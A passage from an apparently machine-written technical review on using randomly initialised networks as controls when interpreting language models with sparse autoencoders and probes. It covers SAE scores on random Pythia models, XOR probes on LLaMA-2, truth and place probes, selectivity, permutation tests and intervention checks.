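The control shows that the fuzzing score measures something. Heap and colleagues list 16 of the control's features, which score between 0.39 and 0.57 even though the model's contextual weights are trained. A feature is hard to explain if "the" has a different vector each time it occurs. The random versions give "the" the same embedding every time, and this consistency seems to be enough for a high average score.

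The score is less sensitive to some other changes. On the model with 1 billion weights, an SAE with only two features per entry and four active at a time reconstructed the vectors much worse than the standard SAE, but its features got similar scores. But cutting the SAE's training data to 1 million tokens sharply lowered the scores in later layers.

An inaccurate explanation can still get a high score. One feature from a random model responds to the end of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Its automatic explanation is the token "ol", often found at the end of words, yet this explanation scores 0.926. The mention of word endings was probably enough to tell most correct highlights from incorrect ones.

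### One token or many

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t)·log p(t)

where p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activity in the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "record" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to many tokens has a high entropy.

Entropy rises with depth only in the trained model. For example, a feature in layer 16 of a random model responds almost only to "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing score of 0.969. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", with an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900.

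Entropy and explanation accuracy together are better evidence of meaning than high entropy alone, which the control has in every layer. In the random models, features that respond to more tokens generally have worse explanations. The trained model also has features that respond to many tokens and still have accurate explanations, which suggests that those tokens share a meaning or function. An average fuzzing score doesn't show this difference, since a feature for one token can score as well as a feature for surnames.

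Part of the reason that SAEs work on random networks is simple algebra. Suppose x = D·s plus noise, where s is a long list of concepts, mostly zeros, and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W·x = (W·D)·s + W·noise

A random network changes the directions that represent concepts, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE can still look for them. The network might also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data and plain Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, and SAEs could reconstruct both outputs with almost equally few active features. They left open whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in transformers.

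Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to average scores and don't claim that SAEs on trained transformers find nothing beyond what random transformers contain. They tested only the Pythia family, with one explaining model, and they cite two contrary results. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automatic explanation scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts, such as "serendipitous", are rare and correspond to particular words, so the text already has the kind of sparse structure that SAEs extract. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be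 rare.

### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values. This comparison tests whether the standard scores depend on the SAE finding the right features. It can't show what the language model learned, because every version of the SAE receives the same vectors from the trained model.

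They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions in W_dec stay random, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions in W_enc stay random, so the SAE can't choose what each feature responds to. It learns only thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction in W_dec can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

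Besides automatic explanation, they used three standard tests. Explained variance measures reconstruction accuracy. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trains a linear probe on that feature alone. Causal editing swaps feature values between two words to change one fact without changing others. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

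The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, with headline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. The 0.79 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, generally the strongest baseline. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a fully frozen decoder and 0.60 with a fully frozen encoder. Causal editing scores fell to 0.57–0.62 with the frozen decoder and 0.63 with the frozen encoder, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had explanation scores above 0.7.

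The SAEs differed least on sparse probing. At one setting, the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, its component at right angles to that point has length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can set the direction of that component. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction reflects a great deal of learning. The results for the fully frozen parts are a better guide to what random features can do, and those results are clearly worse on reconstruction and causal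 editing.

An experiment with known features gives stronger grounds for doubting reconstruction scores. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors with 100 entries, each by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some used much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK, the design that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features, though the choice of SAE design greatly affects how many it recovers. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how SAEs are tested, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

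### The exclusive-or of two features

Linear probes of large models have also produced surprising results, and in one case a random network helped rule out an explanation. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features, a and b, is true when exactly one of them is true. If the four combinations are the corners of a square, no line can separate the corners where the XOR is true from those where it is false. A line can get at most three corners right, for example by answering "a or b", which gives 75% accuracy if all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can beat 75% only if the vectors contain more than a and b separately, such as a direction for the XOR itself.

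In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove the idea that language models make such XORs readable even when they have no obvious use for them. He took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. The two features were whether the text began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". He trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 vector for the final full stop. To his surprise, the probes predicted the XOR of the two features perfectly or almost perfectly on held-out statements.

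One possible explanation was that any large network, trained or not, mixes its inputs in so many non-linear ways that some direction matches the XOR by chance. To test this, Marks made a "reset" copy of LLaMA-2-13B by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the values but destroys the learned arrangement.

| Property | Trained network | Reset network |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Alice:" | Readable | Readable |
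| Contains "not" | Readable | Readable |
| XOR of the two | Perfect or nearly perfect | No better than the 75% baseline |
| Statement is true | Readable | Not readable |

The reset network still gives "Alice" the same embedding every time, so single words remain readable. Its failure on the XOR lies in predicting labels for new statements, not in a lack of dimensions. The vectors have 5,120 entries and the probe had about 2,400 training statements, so by Cover's count a linear probe could fit any labels for those statements if the points were in general position.

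However, the reset experiment had a flaw. Some of the probes scored well below 50%, which is worse than guessing should do. Marks and several commenters traced this to the split between training and test data. The dataset has a fixed balance of true and false statements about each country. If more of the true statements about India end up in the training set, more of the false ones end up in the test set, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth scores below chance.

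Marks then used 10,000 texts that each ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and the scores far below chance disappeared. On the reset network, though, the probe did badly even at telling "true" from "false", which came just before the last word. This makes the new version a weaker test of the XOR, since a probe can't be expected to find the XOR of something it can barely detect. The result fits the earlier finding that random decoders preserve little usable information about the previous word, although shuffled weights may not behave like freshly drawn ones.

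The post and its comments offer several explanations for the trained network's success:

- **Many weak clues.** The model may have learned many features that are slightly more common when a and b occur together, and a probe can add them up. Marks gave this the most weight, though he found it somewhat surprising too.
- **Interference.** The model may represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for instance because the two compete for the same attention heads. If the difference is consistent, a probe can use it.
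- **Speculative computation.** Early layers may compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

All three depend on what the network learned, so they are consistent with the reset result. But random networks don't always fail at XOR. One commenter passed artificial features through ten random layers and found that a probe could read their XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature. The reset result therefore rules out chance mixing only for this network and these statements.

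It is also unclear how general the original finding is. Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. Probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. When Pythia-70M was tested at different points in training, the XOR score exceeded 75% only in the last layer at step 16,000.

The finding matters because a probe trained on data where one feature never varies may fail when that feature changes. Suppose b is always false in the training data. Then a and "a XOR b" have the same value in every example, and a probe for a may learn a mixture of both. When b is true, the two have opposite values, so if they are equally strong in the vectors, they cancel out and accuracy drops to 50%. In Marks's experiments, truth probes transferred well from "Alice:" statements to "Bob:" statements, but less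 well from plain statements to negated ones.

Probes usually generalise better than this, probably because the XOR is a weaker signal. In the trained network, "not" and "Alice" appeared among the three directions in which the vectors varied most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onward. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found something similar in a toy network, where reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single feature. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the single feature.

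### Truth

In the LLaMA experiment, the truth of a statement could not be read after the reset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a more direct version of this control on Llama-3.1-8B. It trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements that assign animals to classes and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROC for layer 12.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
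|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Network with hidden layers | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

This gap is far larger than those for parts of speech. A random network can preserve information about which words occur, but it hasn't learned any facts about animals, so a probe trained on its outputs should do well only if the answer can be inferred from the wording.

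In some datasets, the wording alone is enough to predict which statements are true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on short strings of letters and words from the statements, without using a language model. They scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets but 97–99% on two that compare numbers. A random network might do well on those two as well. When Garg trained the text classifier on the two number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, while published probes on a language model reached 97%. The probes' score on the translations is better evidence of learned truth than a high score within the number datasets.

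If a probe scores much higher on a trained network than on a random one, this shows that the information came from training, but the probe may still be detecting something narrower than truth. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes generalised on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

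### Places and board games

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's vectors for their names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the test for world places on Pythia-160M and on randomly reinitialised copies. Probes did only slightly better on the trained model's layers than on the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was far larger than the variation between random networks, with a Z score of about 25.

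Garg's text baseline helps explain why random weights do so well here. Counts of two- to four-letter strings in the names predict the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.61, because spelling is a clue to language and region. A place whose name ends in "-abad", for example, is probably in Asia. A random network preserves the pieces of each name, so a probe can use the same clues.

Garg calls such a baseline a floor and measures how much of the remaining room a probe covers:

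(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score, which is 1 here. For places in the United States, the floor is 0.46. Across the world and US datasets, the published Llama-2 probes score 63–77% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so spelling is unlikely to explain the whole result. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36. Borough names and street numbers could explain those scores even if the model contains no map.

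In the board game Othello, a move places a disc and flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then probed it for the state of each square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that a non-linear probe got 26.2% of squares wrong with a random network and 1.7% with the trained one. The random network's activations can preserve which moves occurred, but working out the flips takes more computation.

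A simpler baseline does better than the random network. Garg gave a classifier only a record of which player had placed each disc, without flips, and it was right on about 80% of squares. A linear probe on the trained network was right on only 74% when the labels were black, white and empty. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe was right on 99% of squares, against 81% for the classifier without flips. A linear probe can therefore recover the effect of flips from the trained network, but only when the labels match the way the network represents the board.

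## What can be claimed from the gap between trained and random?

Researchers can make four claims from a high probing score for a property such as part of speech, and each needs its own evidence: a probe can decode the property from the network's vectors, the property is easy to decode, training made it easier to decode, and the network uses it to produce its output.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
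|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property | Accuracy on new sentences, compared with guessing the commonest label |
| The property is easy to decode | Accuracy with a small probe or few labels, or a short codelength |
| Training made it easier to decode | The same probe on random networks of the same design |
| The network uses the property | The effect on the output of changing the vectors |

Comparison with a random network tests only the claim about training. A high score on a random copy doesn't make the property any less decodable from the trained network. Nor does the copy help show whether the trained network uses the property, because the copy's own output is meaningless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists mismatches between measurement and claim as one of four ways interpretability studies fail. Its example is a study that presents linear decodability of a concept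 as evidence that the network computes it.

### Trained far above random

A large gap is good evidence that training made the property easier to decode, as long as the random weights have a sensible scale, but it doesn't show what training contributed. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, uses random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted regression. To test whether the content of the training text matters, it compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on code, using the same procedure for both. Comparing with random weights wouldn't be enough for this, since models trained on either kind of text might do better than random ones.

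The gap between trained and random encoders also can't show whether BERT's lead on phrase labels came from grammar or from familiar word combinations. Arps and colleagues needed sentences with substituted words to find out.

### Trained and random about equal

A tie between the trained and random encoders may mean that training added nothing this probe could use, but several other explanations are possible, and some are testable.

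The probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang tested this by comparing the selectivity of probes on ELMo's two contextual layers and on Proj0, an untrained BiLSTM that takes ELMo's embeddings as input. Selectivity is accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on arbitrary tags that a probe can only memorise. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | Real tags, linear | Arbitrary tags, linear | Selectivity, linear | Real tags, hidden layer | Arbitrary tags, hidden layer | Selectivity, hidden layer |
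|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On real part-of-speech tags, ELMo's second layer beats Proj0 by only 0.3 points with a linear probe and loses by 0.1 when the probe has a hidden layer. These accuracies give little sign that the layer learned about parts of speech in training, but its selectivity with the linear probe is 10.8 points higher, because the probe memorises arbitrary tags much less well from it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on Proj0 relies mainly on word identity, while a probe on the second layer has to use something that training produced.

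The conclusion is sound but narrower than it may seem. A probe has to tell individual words apart to memorise arbitrary tags, but it can predict many real tags from the general kind of word alone. ELMo's second layer could therefore have high selectivity by keeping the kind of word, which the trained embeddings already contain, and losing what distinguishes individual words. Proj0 starts from the same embeddings and loses less, so the learned contextual weights must be responsible for the difference. Selectivity can't show whether those weights also made better use of the neighbouring words.

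The contrast is sharper when the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. Hewitt and Liang built a control version of this task by assigning each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe on Proj0 found 79.9% of the real links and did 4.3 points better on the arbitrary ones, whereas on ELMo's second layer it found 84.5% and did 6.2 points worse on the arbitrary ones.

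Hewitt and Liang's error analysis gives an idea of what a larger probe contributes by itself. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the reference tag for "Systems" is singular proper noun. Probes with a hidden layer often labelled such words as plural proper nouns, and linear probes did so much less often. They suspect that the larger probe combined two clues, a plural ending and membership of a name. If so, the probe built part of the category itself, and it could do the same with clues from a random network.

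Researchers still use arbitrary tags as a control. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies them to probes on sparse autoencoder features and also includes a layer 0 baseline.

### Easy test data

Trained and random encoders can also tie because of the test set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filter removes test items that a probe can answer by repeating a training label. They applied it to 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks. On 11 of the datasets, fully random versions of BERT and RoBERTa lost a larger share of their accuracy after filtering than the trained versions did.

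The table shows the accuracy gap between trained and random BERT, in percentage points, for a probe with one hidden layer. The gaps before removal are calculated from the accuracies after removal and the reported percentage drops.

| Task | Test items removed (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 87 | 11.9 | 29.3 |
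| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62 | 28.0 | 42.7 |
| Constituents | 45 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Semantic roles | 32 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Relations between nouns | 3 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that biased test data largely explains why trained and random encoders often score alike, and that codelength may be unnecessary once the biased items are gone. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that repeated items clearly hide part of the gap in several tasks. BERT was already 14.2 points ahead on parts of speech before the filtering, so the experiment didn't start from a tie. The close results that prompted the debate came mostly from LSTMs, often with trained embeddings, and nobody seems to have repeated the filtering on those models.

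The filter also lowers the scores of probes that memorise labels. The paper describes the removed items as ones that occur in the training data with only one label. But only 45% of running words in the *Wall Street Journal* text have a single possible tag, so removing 97% of the items suggests that the filter dropped every item whose word had occurred with the correct tag at least once. That would leave about 1,600 of 56,684 test words, all of them either new to the probe or used with a tag they never had in training, and a probe that memorises labels is bound to do badly on these. Some of the wider gap must also come from BERT's trained embeddings, which help with new words, rather than from what its layers learned about context.

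### Ceilings and weak probes

Part-of-speech tagging leaves little room for any encoder to outperform Proj0, because a hidden-layer probe on Proj0 already matches the 97% rate at which people agree with the reference tags. Even if ELMo had learned parts of speech perfectly, its lead on this test would be tiny. Testing on harder words or training the probe on fewer labels would leave room for a larger difference.

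A probe can also be too weak to find a difference between trained and random encoders, and a tie is then uninformative about what the trained encoder learned. After the filtering, a linear probe decided whether two words are linked with 64.5% accuracy on trained BERT and 63.1% on random BERT. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors before passing them to the probe. A linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it can't check whether the two belong together. The linear probe also nearly tied on the harder of the two coreference tests, scoring 48.4% on trained BERT and 49.7% on random BERT, about what guessing would achieve.

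### Trained below random

Training can make information harder to read, as it did for word identity in several LSTMs. Large language models also lose some word identity. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identified the input token accurately from the earliest layers and least accurately from the middle layers. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end.

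A network may lose word identity because it is building something more abstract. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for abstract syntactic structure in ELMo without using parse trees. They took 150,000 Wikipedia sentences and used BERT to replace most of the content words, producing groups of sentences with similar structure and different meanings. One group contains "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" and "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". They then trained a linear map from 2,048 dimensions to 75 to give similar outputs for pairs of words that occupy the same positions in different sentences of a group.

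To test the map, they took 400,000 words in new sentences and found each word's nearest neighbour among the other vectors. With the original ELMo vectors, the neighbour was the same word 73.6% of the time and had the same grammatical relation to its parent word 58.0% of the time. The map lowered the first figure to 28.4% and raised the second to 69.9%. When they learned the map from a randomly initialised ELMo, the neighbour was the same word 68.0% of the time and had the same relation 46.1% of the time, which is lower than the 58.0% for the original vectors without a map.

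The grammar BERT had learned influenced the training sentences, but both versions of the map were trained on the same sentences, so this doesn't explain the difference. ELMo's trained vectors evidently contain structure that can be separated from word identity. A probe could miss this structure on a task where word identity helps, and could even do better on the random network.

One objection to using random encoders as a control is that they keep words unusually easy to recognise, so their scores on many tasks reflect word identity more than linguistic knowledge. A trained network that encodes grammar at the expense of some word identity could fail to beat that baseline. Acs and colleagues left random models out of their baselines for a similar reason.

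Despite the objection, the control can still test the claim that pretraining made tense easier for a linear probe to read. If the same probe does better on random copies of the network, the claim is false, whatever the reason for the higher score. The objection counts against the further inference that the network learned nothing about tense. To test that, a researcher could use words that are new to the probe, compare selectivity, or remove word identity first, as Ravfogel and colleagues did.

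There is a similar dispute in image classification. Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, and a common check randomises the classifier's layers, starting from the top, to see whether the marks change. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) points out that two methods score poorly on this check but clearly outperform several others when researchers cover the marked regions and measure the effect on the classifier. A randomisation check is therefore a poor way to rank methods. Ranking encoders by their lead over random copies could mislead in a similar way.

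### Testing against many random networks

Most of the comparisons so far use one or a few random networks, so a small gap could be due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many brain regions at once, so the standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability needs similar safeguards, including explicit null models, measures of uncertainty and a clear statement of what is being estimated.

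For a probe, the test works as follows. Draw k random networks, train the same probe on each, and count how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (k + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank in a group made up of itself and k random networks. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(k + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. That minimum is 0.5 with one random network and about 0.17 with the five that Wieting and Kiela drew. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks, and with exactly 19 the trained network has to score higher than all of them. With 99, four can score higher than the trained network and the p-value is still 0.05. A test that also allows for the trained network being worse doubles the smallest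 p-value, so it needs at least 39 random networks to reach 0.05.

The same arithmetic applies to shuffled labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, uses 20 shuffles and notes that its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Testing every layer separately creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Layers of one network aren't independent, but the risk is still well above 5%. One solution is to compare the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer. Another is to choose a single measure before looking at the results, as *Excess Separability* does.

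*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried the test on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Linear probes on averaged BERT vectors beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. At no layer was trained BERT significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random. The paper warns that the other layers don't lack this information, since much of it is in the embeddings and survives the random layers.
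- **Places.** This is the Pythia-160M test described earlier, in which the trained model's last layers clearly beat the random copies. The embeddings alone predict coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, and random layers on top of them lower this to about 0.38 by the last layer.

The trained and random encoders tie on sentiment, so the same rival explanations apply. Much of a review's sentiment can be predicted from particular words, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to show a modest advantage. The result on places should also be compared with the trained embeddings, because a network that only passed them through intact would score about 0.45 at the last layer and easily beat the random copies.

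A trained network can get a small p-value by beating all 19 random copies by a margin too small to matter, because the copies often differ by less than a point. The size of the gap is usually more informative. A badly scaled set of random weights would also give a small p-value. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* describes its random models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null" for its brain comparisons. The same caution is useful here because redrawing the weights changes many things at once, while shuffling labels breaks only the link between vectors and labels. A test with one trained network applies only to that network, so a claim about pretraining in general needs several training runs.

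No direct rebuttal of the proposal seems to have appeared, though the paper addresses some likely objections. One is that better methods would fix the problem without statistics. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on probe size, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. The closest reply is *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which accepts the need for null models but argues that a result can pass them and still fail to support the intended claim.

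### Does the network use the property?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are better at grammar when probes can recover syntax from them more accurately. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe, including the structural probe, on 32 pretrained transformers with up to 8 billion weights. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

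Across the 32 models, how well a probe recovered parse trees explained at most about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Among 13 areas of grammar, only anaphor agreement (the match between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to) showed a significant relationship, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on similarity of meaning between words predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms.

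They also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult suites, whether the structural probe found the most important link, such as the one between a verb and its subject. If models relied on this link, they should tend to choose the right sentence when the probe finds it. In three of the suites, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases for most models, which is similar to what we would see if the two were unrelated. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

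All 32 models in the study were trained. Untrained models would score about 50% on BLiMP and recover trees poorly, so adding a few to the sample would probably produce a strong correlation. That correlation would show only that training improves both scores. For the same reason, a large gap between a trained and a random network is weak evidence that the trained network uses the information a probe recovers. Training improves many things at once, and a network needn't use one of them to achieve another. The study also doesn't show that models ignore syntax, since they may use it in a form these probes don't capture.

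Interventions test more directly whether a network uses information, by changing its vectors and measuring the effect on its output. Agarwal and colleagues report that when Mycal Tucker and colleagues (2021) altered vectors to erase information that a probe had found, a model's behaviour could change in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how often a descriptive result survives an intervention. It trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and linked each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. All 16 artificial null features, such as random directions, failed this test. The researchers then removed each of the strongest real features from the network's vectors and checked whether this hurt predictions of the linked token more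 than other predictions. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The link to a token was therefore meaningful, but for more than half of the features there was no evidence that the network used them as their linked tokens suggested.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that a feature is unused, because networks often have backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B is enough. Switching A on when the input is 0 does change the output, so A has an effect that removing it doesn't reveal.

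Researchers using some causal methods have also found plausible explanations in random networks, so the random control is useful for interventions too. They can run the same search on random copies of the network and require the explanation to fit the trained network better.
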